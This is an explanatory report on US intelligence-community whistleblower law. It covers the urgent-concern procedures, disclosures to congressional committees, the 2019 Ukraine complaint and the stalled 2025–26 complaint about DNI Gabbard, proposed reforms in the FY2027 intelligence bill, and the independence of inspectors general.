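| If that person has a conflict of interest | The complaint goes to the DNI and, for Defense agencies, also to the Secretary of Defense | The complaint goes to the DNI | No procedure |
| Start of the 14 days | Employee's confirmation | Receipt of the complaint, as of March 2024 | Employee's confirmation |

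Under section 416, employees and contractors of the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office can report to the Defense Department's inspector general, either directly or through their own agency's inspector general. They can also report to the ICIG, as can employees of the CIA and the FBI.

The choice of inspector general affects who sees the complaint next. If an NSA employee accuses the agency's director, she may prefer the ICIG, who would send the complaint to the DNI. If she accuses the DNI, she has a good reason to use the Defense inspector general, because section 3033 has no procedure for a DNI with a conflict of interest. Even the conflict procedure in section 416 works only if the agency head admits the conflict and returns the complaint.

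Since December 2024, former employees have been able to use sections 416 and 3033 for matters connected with their employment, so someone who resigns in protest keeps access to the route.

### Going straight to a committee

Section 3234 protects a direct disclosure to an intelligence committee or one of its members. Such a disclosure differs from an urgent concern in three practical ways.

Section 3234 can cover less serious matters than the urgent-concern route. If an auditor at the National Reconnaissance Office finds that her office has mismanaged a small maintenance contract, her evidence may satisfy section 3234 even if the mismanagement is not "serious or flagrant" enough for an urgent concern.

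This route also keeps the complaint from the agency at first. An inspector general generally may not reveal an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation. But an urgent concern then goes to the agency head, who may be able to guess the author from the details. DeVine notes that the confidentiality rule binds only the inspector general, not others who learn the name, such as a journalist or a member of Congress.

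A direct disclosure to Congress, however, does not require anyone to act. It triggers no credibility finding and no deadline, and a busy committee may never follow it up. A complaint that an inspector general has endorsed is harder to ignore.

### Must the urgent-concern steps come first?

The statutes do not clearly settle whether an employee with an urgent concern may skip the inspector general and rely on section 3234.

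An agency could argue that a direct disclosure to the committees is unlawful, and therefore unprotected, if the employee skipped the required steps. Section 3033 allows an employee to contact the committees directly "only if" he or she has given notice and followed the security direction, and section 3234 protects only a "lawful" disclosure. The agency could add that PPD-19 originally protected disclosures to the committees only when they followed this procedure. In one passage, DeVine gives the argument some support by describing a protected disclosure as one that follows the ICWPA process.

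The employee has the better argument from the text. The "only if" condition applies to direct contact after an inspector general has failed to find a complaint credible or to transmit it accurately. It does not mention employees who never used the procedure. Under the statutes, an employee "may", not must, report to the inspector general. In its 1998 report on the House bill that led to the ICWPA, the U.S. Congress called the route "an additional procedure", which suggests that it was not meant to be the only one. Congress also listed the intelligence committees separately from the inspectors general in the 2014 ban on reprisal, and the separate listing would add little if employees always had to start with an inspector general.

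The executive branch has partly accepted this reading. DeVine reports that the DNI's directive on whistleblowers, Intelligence Community Directive 120, has allowed protected disclosures to the committees and their members since April 2016. An agency would find it hard to punish an employee for using a route the directive allows, especially if the information was unclassified.

Disclosing classified information is riskier because the directive does not define a "lawful" disclosure, and there is still a gap in clearance protection for disclosures to the committees. Filing with an inspector general first is safer, even if the law does not require it.

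### Who in Congress may hear about a compartmented program

Only named people may see the details of a compartmented program. The urgent-concern statutes and section 3234 both list the intelligence committees as recipients, but some secret programs have other overseers, and not every committee member knows about every program.

The most restricted intelligence briefings go to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. Under the law on covert action, the President can limit notice of an operation to this group in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests.

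The rule limits what the President must tell Congress. It does not create a separate channel for whistleblowers, and section 3234 does not mention the Gang of Eight. The group's four committee leaders plainly count as members of the intelligence committees. Its four party leaders have a weaker but reasonable claim to count, since they are ex officio members without a vote. A CIA officer who told an ordinary member of the Senate committee about an illegal covert action could cite section 3234, but the agency might answer that the disclosure was unlawful because that member had no access to the operation.

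Section 119 of title 10 governs the Defense Department's special access programs. The department reports on them to the armed services and appropriations committees, and normally must notify those committees 30 days before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense can omit details of the most sensitive programs from the regular reports and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

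This arrangement fits badly with the whistleblower laws. Suppose a civilian NSA engineer learns of a dangerous defect in a secret weapon. The members of Congress who know about the weapon may sit on the armed services committees, which are not on the list in section 3234. The intelligence committees are on the list, but they may not know about the weapon, and the defect may not relate to an intelligence activity at all. So the Defense Department's inspector general is the safer recipient. A service member may write to any member of Congress but cannot give the recipient access to the program.

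The armed services committees can sometimes learn about a problem through the ICIG. If the ICIG reports a particularly serious or flagrant problem on its own initiative, the DNI must send the report to the intelligence committees within seven days. Any part about a component of a department must go at the same time to the committees with jurisdiction over that department. A report of a serious problem at the NSA could therefore reach the armed services committees, but the employee who found the problem could not require this. The urgent-concern steps include no similar requirement to inform other committees.

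Since December 2024, sections 416 and 3033 have treated an employee's disclosure to an inspector general as authorized even if the employee had no clearance or authority for the information, provided the employee otherwise follows security procedures. An employee who comes across a compartmented program without authority to know about it can therefore report it this way without violating nondisclosure agreements or the laws against unauthorized disclosure. The change does not allow anyone to take documents home, and it does not apply to disclosures to Congress.

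### The constitutional disagreement

Presidents and Congress disagree about whether a statute can give employees a right to share classified information with Congress without permission. Presidents object, citing their roles as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. In a 1996 opinion, Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to disclose national security information to its members without official authorization. The department repeated this position in its 1998 testimony on the whistleblower bills.

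President Clinton signed the ICWPA into law in October 1998 as part of a larger intelligence act. In his signing statement, he maintained that the act left intact his constitutional authority to review and, if appropriate, control the disclosure of certain classified information to Congress. A President can use a signing statement to tell agencies how to read a statute, but the statement does not change the statute.

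Congress took the opposite view in the act's findings. According to DeVine, it declared that it has a "need to know" about alleged misconduct anywhere in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. Need-to-know is the executive branch's own test for sharing classified information. If Congress meets that test because of its constitutional duties, an agency head cannot withhold a complaint from the committees on the ground that they don't need to see it.

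Congress and the President could both accept the 1998 procedure because it left open whether the President may withhold the information from Congress. The agency head "shall" forward the complaint, but the President's officials can first read it, comment on it and decide how an employee can contact the committees safely. The wording favors Congress on whether the committees receive a complaint, since officials may direct only "how" the employee contacts them. But a President who believes that the Constitution allows him to withhold the information will not accept that the statute settles the question.

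The inspector general has sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, but a President could accept that decision and still claim executive privilege, the asserted right to keep certain communications from Congress. In 2019 the acting DNI cited privilege as a reason for withholding the Ukraine complaint, separately from the Justice Department's argument about the definition of an urgent concern. Because the statutes bar judicial review of the steps in this process, a whistleblower's complaint is unlikely to lead to a court ruling on the dispute.

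### David Grusch's complaint

David Grusch's complaint to the ICIG led to action in Congress, although it concerned highly secret programs. Grusch, a veteran of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, alleged that the United States possessed exotic craft of unknown origin and that officials had hidden the programs from Congress. Such concealment, if it occurred, would clearly count as willful withholding under the definition of an urgent concern.

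The Debrief, which first reported the complaint in June 2023, describes it as "deemed credible and urgent" and credits it with helping to prompt congressional hearings. The article does not identify who made that judgment, but the statute assigns it to the inspector general. In July 2023 Grusch testified before a House Oversight subcommittee. He repeatedly declined to give details outside a secure setting, so the subcommittee could not test his most important claims in public.

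The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates unexplained sightings, reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence of such technology. The Debrief criticizes historical errors in that report, and the office belongs to the department that Grusch accused of hiding programs. Both are reasons for caution about the report, but neither is evidence that the craft exist. Grusch testified that he had learned much of what he knew by interviewing other people. An inspector general could assess within 14 days whether he was sincere, had spoken to people with relevant access and gave a consistent account, but establishing whether the craft existed would have required access to the programs.

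## Two complaints that were held up: 2019 and 2025–26

In 2019 and again in 2025, a complaint to the ICIG stalled in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The first concerned President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The ICIG found it credible and urgent, but the acting DNI withheld it after Justice Department lawyers told him the law did not require him to forward it to Congress. The second concerned DNI Tulsi Gabbard. The ICIG could not decide whether it was credible, so the whistleblower asked to contact Congress directly. More than eight months later, the whistleblower was still waiting for Gabbard's instructions on how to do that.

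### The Ukraine complaint

On July 25, 2019, Trump asked President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son Hunter. An intelligence employee heard about the call from other officials and sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, on August 12. The employee alleged that Trump was using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election.

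Atkinson sent the complaint to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, on August 26, the last day of the 14-day period. In his covering letter, he wrote that the employee had relevant expertise and official access to some of the information, and that his office's inquiries supported the account. He concluded that the complaint appeared credible.

Atkinson considered the complaint urgent partly because the call might have broken the federal law against soliciting a campaign contribution, or any other thing of value, from a foreigner. Even if it had not, he thought that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election would be committing a serious abuse, and would be exposed to pressure from any foreign intelligence service that knew about it. The definition of an urgent concern also required a connection to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. He found that connection in the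 DNI's duties as head of the intelligence community, which include assessing foreign interference in elections.

### The Justice Department's reply

Maguire had until September 2 to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. He first went to the White House counsel's office because the complaint described the president's conversation with a foreign leader, which he thought executive privilege might cover. Then he asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, whether he had to forward the complaint.

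The office replied on September 3 that he did not. Its lawyers argued that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, and that the president is not a member of the intelligence community. They said the DNI's responsibility for assessing election interference did not change this, because the call was not part of any intelligence operation. Any evidence the employee had of a crime, they said, should go to the Justice Department.

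The lawyers had a reasonable argument about the definition. The phrase "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" describes a satellite program more naturally than a president's phone call. On Atkinson's reading, much misconduct involving foreign governments could qualify, because studying foreign governments is part of intelligence agencies' work. The lawyers' conclusion that Maguire could therefore keep the complaint is harder to defend. The statute required the DNI to forward what the inspector general sent and did not mention any power to review the finding first.

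In October 2019, dozens of inspectors general signed a letter asking the department to withdraw or change the opinion. They warned that employees would be less willing to come forward if agency lawyers could overrule the office that had received the complaint. In January 2021, a senator told the Senate that the outgoing administration "broke the law" when it withheld the complaint from Congress (Congressional Record, 2021).

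### How the complaint came out

Atkinson disagreed with the opinion but did not send the complaint to Congress himself. On September 9 he told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, subpoenaed the complaint four days later, and newspapers soon reported that it concerned Trump and Ukraine. On September 25 the White House published its record of the call. The committees received the complaint the same day, 23 days after the statutory deadline, and it became public the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

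The complaint reached Congress through Atkinson's notice, a subpoena and heavy press attention rather than through the seven-day rule. The notice mattered most. If Atkinson had kept quiet after the Justice Department overruled him, the committee might not have known there was a complaint to ask for.

If the same complaint arrived today, the sole authority Congress gave the ICIG in 2022 would prevent a DNI from relying on such an opinion. But the 2022 amendments did not address executive privilege, which was Maguire's other reason for caution. They also did not give employees an express right to go to the committees when a DNI withholds a credible complaint from them.

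### Gabbard's criticism of Atkinson

Gabbard revived the dispute over the Ukraine complaint in April 2026 by declassifying Atkinson's investigative papers. In the accompanying ODNI press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), she accused him of "putting political motivations over the truth" and of exceeding his authority. Atkinson had interviewed only the whistleblower, a friend of the whistleblower, and two character references, none of whom had heard the call. He knew that the White House had a record of the conversation but never asked to see it.

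It is fair to criticize Atkinson for judging the complaint without the record of the call, since it was the best evidence available. He explained in his August 2019 letter that he did not think he needed the record to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, and that he doubted he could get it before his 14 days ran out. The record the White House later published confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into the Bidens. People still disagree about whether he made American help conditional on an investigation. Gabbard points out that the friend, whom her office calls Witness 2, admitted having to "read between the lines" to see an exchange of favors.

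Her objection to secondhand evidence is weaker, because the statute does not require firsthand knowledge. She also repeated a charge that, within months of the call, Atkinson's office had dropped such a requirement from its complaint form. His office had responded in September 2019 that the employee used a form dating from May 2018 and that the office had never required firsthand knowledge.

The documents are more damaging to the whistleblower. Atkinson's investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, and the whistleblower did not mention having already spoken to Democratic staff of the House intelligence committee. The whistleblower called the ICIG's office to admit this in October 2019, after the press had reported it. If the investigators had known in August, they might have looked harder at the whistleblower's motives.

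Atkinson told Maguire in the August letter that his office had found some signs of an arguable political bias on the whistleblower's part, but that they did not change his finding. Gabbard quotes later testimony in which Atkinson said he never considered the whistleblower politically biased. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, though the whistleblower's politics did not affect what Trump said on the call.

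Gabbard also faulted Atkinson for disregarding the Justice Department. Her press release says in one place that he transmitted the complaint to Congress, and in another that he informed the House committee of its existence. The second account is correct. The Justice Department did reject his separate criminal referral after finding "no campaign finance violation". That finding does not show the complaint was false, since an abuse can be serious without being a crime.

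Two days after the press release, Gabbard's office confirmed that it had sent the Justice Department at least one criminal referral, according to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026). By the article's account, the office wanted both Atkinson and the whistleblower investigated, although the published documents contained no direct evidence of a crime. Whatever happens to the referral, future inspectors general will know that finding a complaint credible can lead to one, even almost seven years later.

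### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

By then Gabbard was the subject of a stalled complaint. According to Bertrand (2026), reporting for CNN, an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, again for political purposes.

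The dates come mainly from a February 2026 letter by Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit legal group that represents the employee. In the letter, the group argues the employee's case, but it quotes the ICIG's correspondence for the most important steps.

- Mid-April 2025: The whistleblower sent the ICIG a one-page complaint.
- May 21: The whistleblower completed the complaint by adding classified evidence that the ICIG's investigators had requested. Gabbard had placed an adviser in the ICIG's office 12 days earlier.
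- June 4: The office of the acting ICIG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that it could not determine whether they appeared credible.
- June 6: The office informed the whistleblower, who asked the same day for direction on how to contact the intelligence committees. Johnson's lawyer passed the request to the acting general counsel in the DNI's office.
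- June 9: After receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second.
- November 21: The whistleblower's lawyers renewed the request in a letter to Gabbard.
- February 2, 2026: Christopher Fox, the new ICIG, showed a redacted copy of the complaint to the Gang of Eight, 257 days after the whistleblower had completed it.

If Johnson had found the complaint credible in June, Gabbard would have had seven days to forward it. Because Johnson reached no conclusion, the whistleblower had to use the direct route, which has no deadline for the required security direction. The ICIG was applying a statutory procedure meant for complaints it does not find credible. The next step then depended on Gabbard, whom the complaint accused.

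The whistleblower learned of the June 9 finding only in February, though the three-day notice rule probably required Johnson's office to report it by June 12. Fox wrote that the finding "had no legal effect" on the right to go to the committees. But for eight months the whistleblower's side pressed its case without knowing that the ICIG had already rejected half of it.

### Why the direction did not come

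Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, set out her position in a letter that the whistleblower's lawyers received on February 9. He wrote that the law "does not provide a timeline" for security guidance in these circumstances, and that Gabbard had followed the law throughout. He also blamed the whistleblower for the difficulty, saying that the whistleblower had taken the unprecedented step of putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form and so made the whole complaint as hard to handle as the intelligence itself.

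Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, accused the whistleblower of "submitting a baseless complaint and then burying it in highly classified information" in a statement published by the Latin Times (2026). She also said that the ICIG had found that the allegations against Gabbard did not appear credible. This was true of the first allegation, but Johnson never reached a finding on the second, which concerned an agency's lawyers.

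Fox supported the claim that the material was unusually sensitive, telling the committees that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. Only one earlier case, in 2020, had required hand-delivering papers to Congress. The agency that produced the report would ordinarily have limited it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight.

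The whistleblower's lawyers, Andrew Bakaj and Mark Zaid, agreed that the information needed protection but did not accept that this should take eight months. They also disputed Dever's account of the form. Their client recalled writing a single page with no compartmented information because it was unclear who in the ICIG's office might read it. The investigators then asked for the evidence and told the whistleblower where and how to submit it. If this is right, the whistleblower made the complaint harder to deliver by cooperating with the investigators.

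The sensitivity of the report explains why officials would want a courier and a secure room, but not why the delay was this long, because the originating agency already had a standing rule for briefing the Gang of Eight. A direction could also have named a room, a date and the people allowed to attend without containing any intelligence.

Gabbard gave another explanation, according to a February 24 letter from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees (Senator Warner's office, 2026). She claimed that her former acting general counsel, Charles Newman, had never told her that she owed the whistleblower a direction. Her claim is compatible with the ICIG's records, since Johnson's lawyer had been asking Newman's office about the matter at least once a month. It would mean that a lawyer can stop a complaint by not telling the director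 about it. But it explains less of the delay after November 21, when Bakaj addressed a letter to Gabbard herself, and none of the delay after February 2.

Fox also gave the government shutdown, staff turnover and the legal complexity of the allegations as reasons for the slow delivery to Congress, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Independent (2026). The White House had also reviewed the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege. The shutdown began in October 2025, so it cannot explain the first four months of the delay.

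Press attention may have helped in the end. Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, credits "a series of front-page articles" with forcing the ICIG to share the complaint. The timing only partly supports this. Coleman was responding to the Wall Street Journal's report on February 2, the day the Gang of Eight saw the complaint, so most of the coverage came afterward. Officials may have acted because they knew the first article was coming.

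### Whether showing it to eight members was enough

On February 3 the lawyers learned that Gabbard's office had given the ICIG, but not them, guidance on contacting the committees. In a letter that day, Whistleblower Aid (2026) told Gabbard that Bakaj would contact the committees himself and offer an unclassified briefing unless guidance arrived by February 6.

Dever's letter came instead. He warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges for revealing classified material in such a briefing, Newsday reported, and wrote of the proposed appearance before Congress that "this is not it". Nextgov's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) quoted a similar warning from the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, about the harm mishandled secrets could do. In a February 9 letter published by Whistleblower Aid (2026), Bakaj then asked the committees'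 leaders to help him get an answer from Gabbard.

The two sides disagreed about what the law still required. Dever argued that the DNI's office had met its obligations when Fox hand-delivered the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. He also argued that the whistleblower could tell Congress that a complaint existed but not describe its contents.

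Bakaj and Zaid replied that Dever had merged the right to reveal that a complaint exists with the separate right to take its substance to the committees. Their reading is better, because the statute would have no reason to make complainants obtain a security direction first if they could reveal only that a complaint existed. A meeting also lets the employee explain the complaint, which the ICIG's delivery of a redacted document does not. The lawyers added that their client interpreted the complaint differently from Fox, who had seen only the file.

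Calling the right "absolute" overstated the case, since the right depends on the DNI's direction. Warner and Himes wrote that the DNI has a duty to provide that direction. This is a sensible inference, because a DNI could otherwise defeat the right by staying silent, but the text places the condition on the employee and does not expressly require the DNI to act.

Fox took a more cautious position than either side. He wrote that he would not have classed the complaint as an urgent concern if he had reviewed it from the start, but that he "must respect the lawful determination" of his predecessor.

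### The claim of executive privilege

Some members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report underlying the complaint. Gabbard's office told them that the intelligence community could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", so the group could not check the complaint against its source.

Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report. They wrote that executive privilege typically protects discussions between a president and senior advisers, whereas the oversight committees have long received intelligence reports on request. They also argued that the privilege could not apply if press accounts were right that the intelligence involved a conversation about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, who was not a senior official. The complaint was too heavily redacted for them to confirm those accounts, so they asked Gabbard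 whether Trump had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had.

Maguire had also raised privilege in 2019, but the issue faded after the White House published its record of the call. In 2026 the privilege claim still covered the evidence after members had seen the complaint. A whistleblower can therefore get through every other step and Congress can still have no way to test the allegation.

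### What followed

Bakaj and Zaid gave Gabbard until February 13 to provide direction and threatened to sue in federal court if she did not. Warner and Himes confirmed on February 24, 263 days after the first request, that she still had not. No direction or lawsuit has become public since then. The statute's bar on judicial review would have made a suit difficult to win.

Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026. According to PBS, Trump named Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director, then nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, after Congress pressed for a permanent replacement. ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported on July 28 that the Senate had confirmed Clayton by 51 votes to 47. Whoever holds the office can give the direction, so Clayton could do so at any time. Unlike Gabbard, he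 is not the subject of the complaint.

### The seven-day rule in section 306

Section 306 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is meant to prevent a similar delay. Employees would still have to obtain a security direction, but if the DNI did not provide one within seven calendar days of an employee's notice, the employee could go to the committees without it. The section would make the same change for CIA employees waiting for the CIA director. The bill was still pending when the committee filed its report in August.

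Under this rule, the 2025 whistleblower could have contacted the committees after June 13, 2025. Newman's alleged failure to tell Gabbard would not have delayed this, because the seven days run from when the employee gives notice, not from when the DNI hears about it.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 306 requires inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven days, but the bill contains no such requirement. It leaves that task to the DNI and the CIA director, and no longer requires the employee to wait if they don't perform it. Senator Ron Wyden described the provision more accurately in his minority views, where he welcomed it as a way to stop the two directors from thwarting whistleblowers by denying them guidance.

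The difference could matter if a DNI ignores a request and the inspector general also sends nothing. Under the bill's text, the employee may go to the committees on the eighth day. An agency lawyer who goes by the committee's description could tell the employee to keep waiting for the inspector general. A court would normally follow the text, but an employee who could lose a clearance may not want to rely on that.

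Section 306 also has three gaps. The first is that it does not amend section 416 of title 5, which covers complaints to the Defense Department's inspector general. The seven-day deadline would therefore apply to an NSA analyst's complaint if she took it to the ICIG, but not if she took it to the Defense Department's inspector general. She would lose the deadline if she avoided the ICIG because her complaint accused the DNI.

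The section would not have helped in 2019 either, because it changes only the route by which employees take complaints directly to Congress. That route opens when an inspector general finds a complaint not credible or fails to forward it accurately. Atkinson found the Ukraine complaint credible and forwarded it to Maguire, who withheld it from Congress.

The bill also does not address a direction that arrives on time but is useless. A DNI could answer on the sixth day that the employee may speak only to the Gang of Eight, at a briefing that the DNI's office will schedule later. The exception would not apply because the employee would have received a direction. An employee to whom the exception did apply would still have to follow the ordinary rules for classified information and find a secure room and a listener with the right access.

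### The protections that Congress left out

The committee approved the bill by 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026, but rejected a broader whistleblower amendment from Wyden by 9 to 8. All eight Democrats and independents, including Warner, voted for the amendment, and all nine Republicans, including the chairman, Tom Cotton, voted against it. Cotton still reported the bill with section 306 in it, so the narrower change had support from both parties.

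Wyden complained that the bill omits whistleblower protections that the committee had included in earlier bills, some of them for five years in a row. That period includes the committee's work on the fiscal 2026 act, but the final act's table of contents lists no whistleblower section. The protections appear to have been removed before the act became law in December 2025, and the committee did not restore them in spring 2026.

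Section 306 also leaves unresolved one of Wyden's older concerns, that some whistleblowers do not want a director to see the details of their complaint because they fear retaliation. An employee who used the seven-day rule would still have to send the DNI a statement of the complaint first, even if the complaint was against the DNI.

Section 608 of the same bill addresses criminal referrals like the one that Gabbard's office sent in April. An intelligence agency could still refer a current or former employee to the Justice Department, but its general counsel would have to notify the intelligence committees.

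## How independent the inspectors general are

A whistleblower with classified information is usually safest starting with an inspector general, who works inside the agency that the complaint may accuse. This works only if the inspector general can pursue a complaint that the agency's leaders would rather drop. The Congressional Research Service primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) notes that independence has no standard definition. In practice, it depends on who can appoint and remove the inspector general, who controls the office's budget, which records the office can see, and whether anyone can stop an inquiry.

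An office can be strong on one of these points and weak on another. The ICIG needs Senate confirmation, which gives the office some distance from the DNI, but the DNI can halt the ICIG's investigations. Independence also depends on character. The primer quotes a 1989 report in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, called independence largely "a state of mind of the auditor".

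### Appointment, removal and money

Federal statutes create 70 inspectors general, seven of which matter most to intelligence and defense whistleblowers. The ICIG and the CIA's inspector general each have their own statute. The other five come under the Inspector General Act of 1978: one for the whole Defense Department and one each for the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA).

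| | ICIG and CIA | Defense Department, NSA and NRO | DIA and NGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | Head of the agency |
| Who can remove | President | President | Head of the agency |
| Who must receive 30 days' notice of removal | The intelligence committees | Both houses of Congress | Both houses of Congress |
| Separate appropriations account | Yes | Yes | No |

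The inspectors general of the DIA and the NGA have the least formal independence. A DIA analyst who accuses the agency's director of wrongdoing would be reporting to an inspector general whom that director appointed and can remove. The analyst would do better to go to the Defense Department's inspector general or the ICIG. The NSA and the NRO had the same arrangement until Congress made their inspectors general presidential appointees in 2014. Presidential appointment keeps directors from choosing who investigates them, though some observers think it makes the job more political.

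The law requires the President to choose inspectors general for their integrity and professional ability, without regard to political affiliation. The Intelligence Community's inspector general must also have experience in intelligence or national security. The Defense Department's inspector general cannot be a member of the armed forces, active or reserve.

The seven inspectors general have no fixed terms and can be removed without cause. The Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term and can be removed early only for cause, by a large majority of the service's governors and regulators. The President can dismiss the ICIG for any reason, but section 3033 of title 50 requires him to send the intelligence committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand. He must also identify any inquiry into the ICIG that relates to the removal. He generally cannot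 put the ICIG on leave during those 30 days, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the notice rule.

When the ICIG leaves, the office's first assistant normally takes over. The President can pick someone else, but that person must have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, hold a senior pay grade and have relevant skills. The intelligence committees must also get 30 days' notice. The experience requirement prevents the President from moving a White House aide straight into the job, but it would not exclude a political appointee who had already spent three months in an inspector general's office and met the other conditions.

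The budget rules mostly make cuts visible to Congress. Each of these inspectors general prepares a separate budget request, and the President's budget must list the original figure beside the President's own. An inspector general who thinks the lower figure would "substantially inhibit" the work can say so in the same document. After Congress provides the money, a separate account makes it harder for the agency to spend it on something else, but the DIA and the NGA fund their inspectors general from the agency's own account.

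### Access to records

The ICIG has a right to see all records about the programs the office oversees and to question any intelligence employee or contractor. Under Section 3033, a document's classification or compartmentation is not in itself a sufficient reason to refuse access. The DNI must ensure that employees who fail to cooperate face administrative action, which can include dismissal.

The ICIG cannot subpoena an intelligence agency. If an agency refuses to hand over a file, the ICIG must either ask the DNI to intervene or tell Congress. The ICIG's semiannual report must certify whether the office has had "full and direct access" to the information it needed, so the intelligence committees should eventually learn of a refusal. A complainant whose evidence is in a withheld file could wait months for that report.

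### The power to halt an inquiry

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter, most agency heads may not stop an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, but the intelligence and defense agencies are exceptions.

Under section 3033(f), the DNI may prohibit the ICIG from beginning, continuing or completing any investigation, inspection, audit or review if the DNI determines that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Within seven days, the DNI must send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons, classified as appropriate. The DNI must also tell the ICIG about the statement, and provide a copy if that would not expose intelligence sources and methods. The ICIG may then send comments to the committees.

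Suppose the ICIG is investigating whether an agency misled Congress about a failed surveillance program, and the DNI halts the work on March 1. The DNI must give the committees the reasons by March 8. The committees can question the DNI, hold hearings or threaten the budget, but section 3033 gives them no vote on the halt. The section also sets no expiry date for the halt and makes no exception for inquiries into the DNI's own conduct.

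The DNI's power to stop an inquiry has legitimate uses. For example, an investigator who interviews staff and copies files during an undercover operation could expose the operation. Avoiding embarrassment is not a lawful reason, but the DNI decides whether a reason is good enough. Because the statement of reasons can be classified, the public may never learn that the DNI stopped an inquiry.

It is less clear whether the DNI could use section 3033(f) to stop the ICIG from assessing an urgent concern. A DNI might argue that the 14-day credibility assessment is a "review", which the section allows the DNI to block. The ICIG could answer that Congress imposed a separate duty to assess credibility and gave the ICIG sole authority over what counts as an urgent concern. If the DNI prevailed, the employee could still try to go directly to the intelligence committees, but would need direction from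 the same DNI on how to contact them securely.

The CIA director has a similar power over the CIA's inspector general. The U.S. Code sets the same "vital national security interests" test and seven-day deadline, and it expressly lets the director block subpoenas as well.

The Secretary of Defense has broader control. *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense* (5 U.S.C. § 408) places the department's inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" whenever an audit, investigation or subpoena requires access to sensitive information about operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can block the inquiry, the subpoena or access to the information if this is necessary to preserve "the national security interests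 of the United States", and the statute does not require those interests to be "vital".

Congress may also wait longer for an explanation. The inspector general has 30 days to report that the secretary has used the power, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons, so Congress might not see them until 60 days after an investigation is blocked. The rule is better than the DNI's in one respect, because the first report comes from the official whose work was stopped. Both statements go to the armed services committees and other appropriate committees of Congress. Section 408 does not name the intelligence committees, even when the blocked inquiry concerns intelligence.

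The Defense Department's inspector general is less independent than the title suggests when a complaint concerns a secret weapon or surveillance program, because nearly everything the investigators would need to see falls into a category that the secretary of defense controls.

### The removals of January 2025

In January 2025, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. The Defense Department's inspector general was among them, according to *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025).

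The reasons Trump gave reporters came after the removals and were not case-specific. He said that he did not know the people concerned, but that "some people thought that some were unfair or some were not doing their job", and he called the removals "a very standard thing to do". A new president may reasonably want to replace an inspector general who performs badly, and the statute does not prevent this. President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general in 2024 under the new notice requirements.

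Some of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge agreed that the removals were unlawful but declined to order reinstatement at that stage of the case, reasoning that Trump could give Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. The notice rule therefore does little to protect an inspector general's job. It gives Congress a month to object, but a president who ignores the rule may face no practical consequence in court.

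Congress could try to require good cause for removing an inspector general. The Supreme Court ruled on such protections for other officials in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much room that decision leaves for Congress to protect inspectors general this way.

Removals also leave vacancies, which remained unusually common in 2025 and 2026, partly because nominations and confirmations were slow. Critics of long vacancies say an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason not to upset the people who decide who gets it. Others, including some inspectors general whom GAO surveyed, reply that acting officials have the same legal powers and are usually career staff who value their independence. Both views can be true of different people, but a complainant whose case depends on a difficult judgment about the agency's head has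 reason to prefer an inspector general who is not hoping to be appointed.

### Political staff in the watchdog's office

Gabbard placed an adviser in the ICIG's office in May 2025, while that office was considering the complaint against her. This account comes from the whistleblower's lawyers, and the timing does not prove that the adviser influenced how the office handled the complaint.

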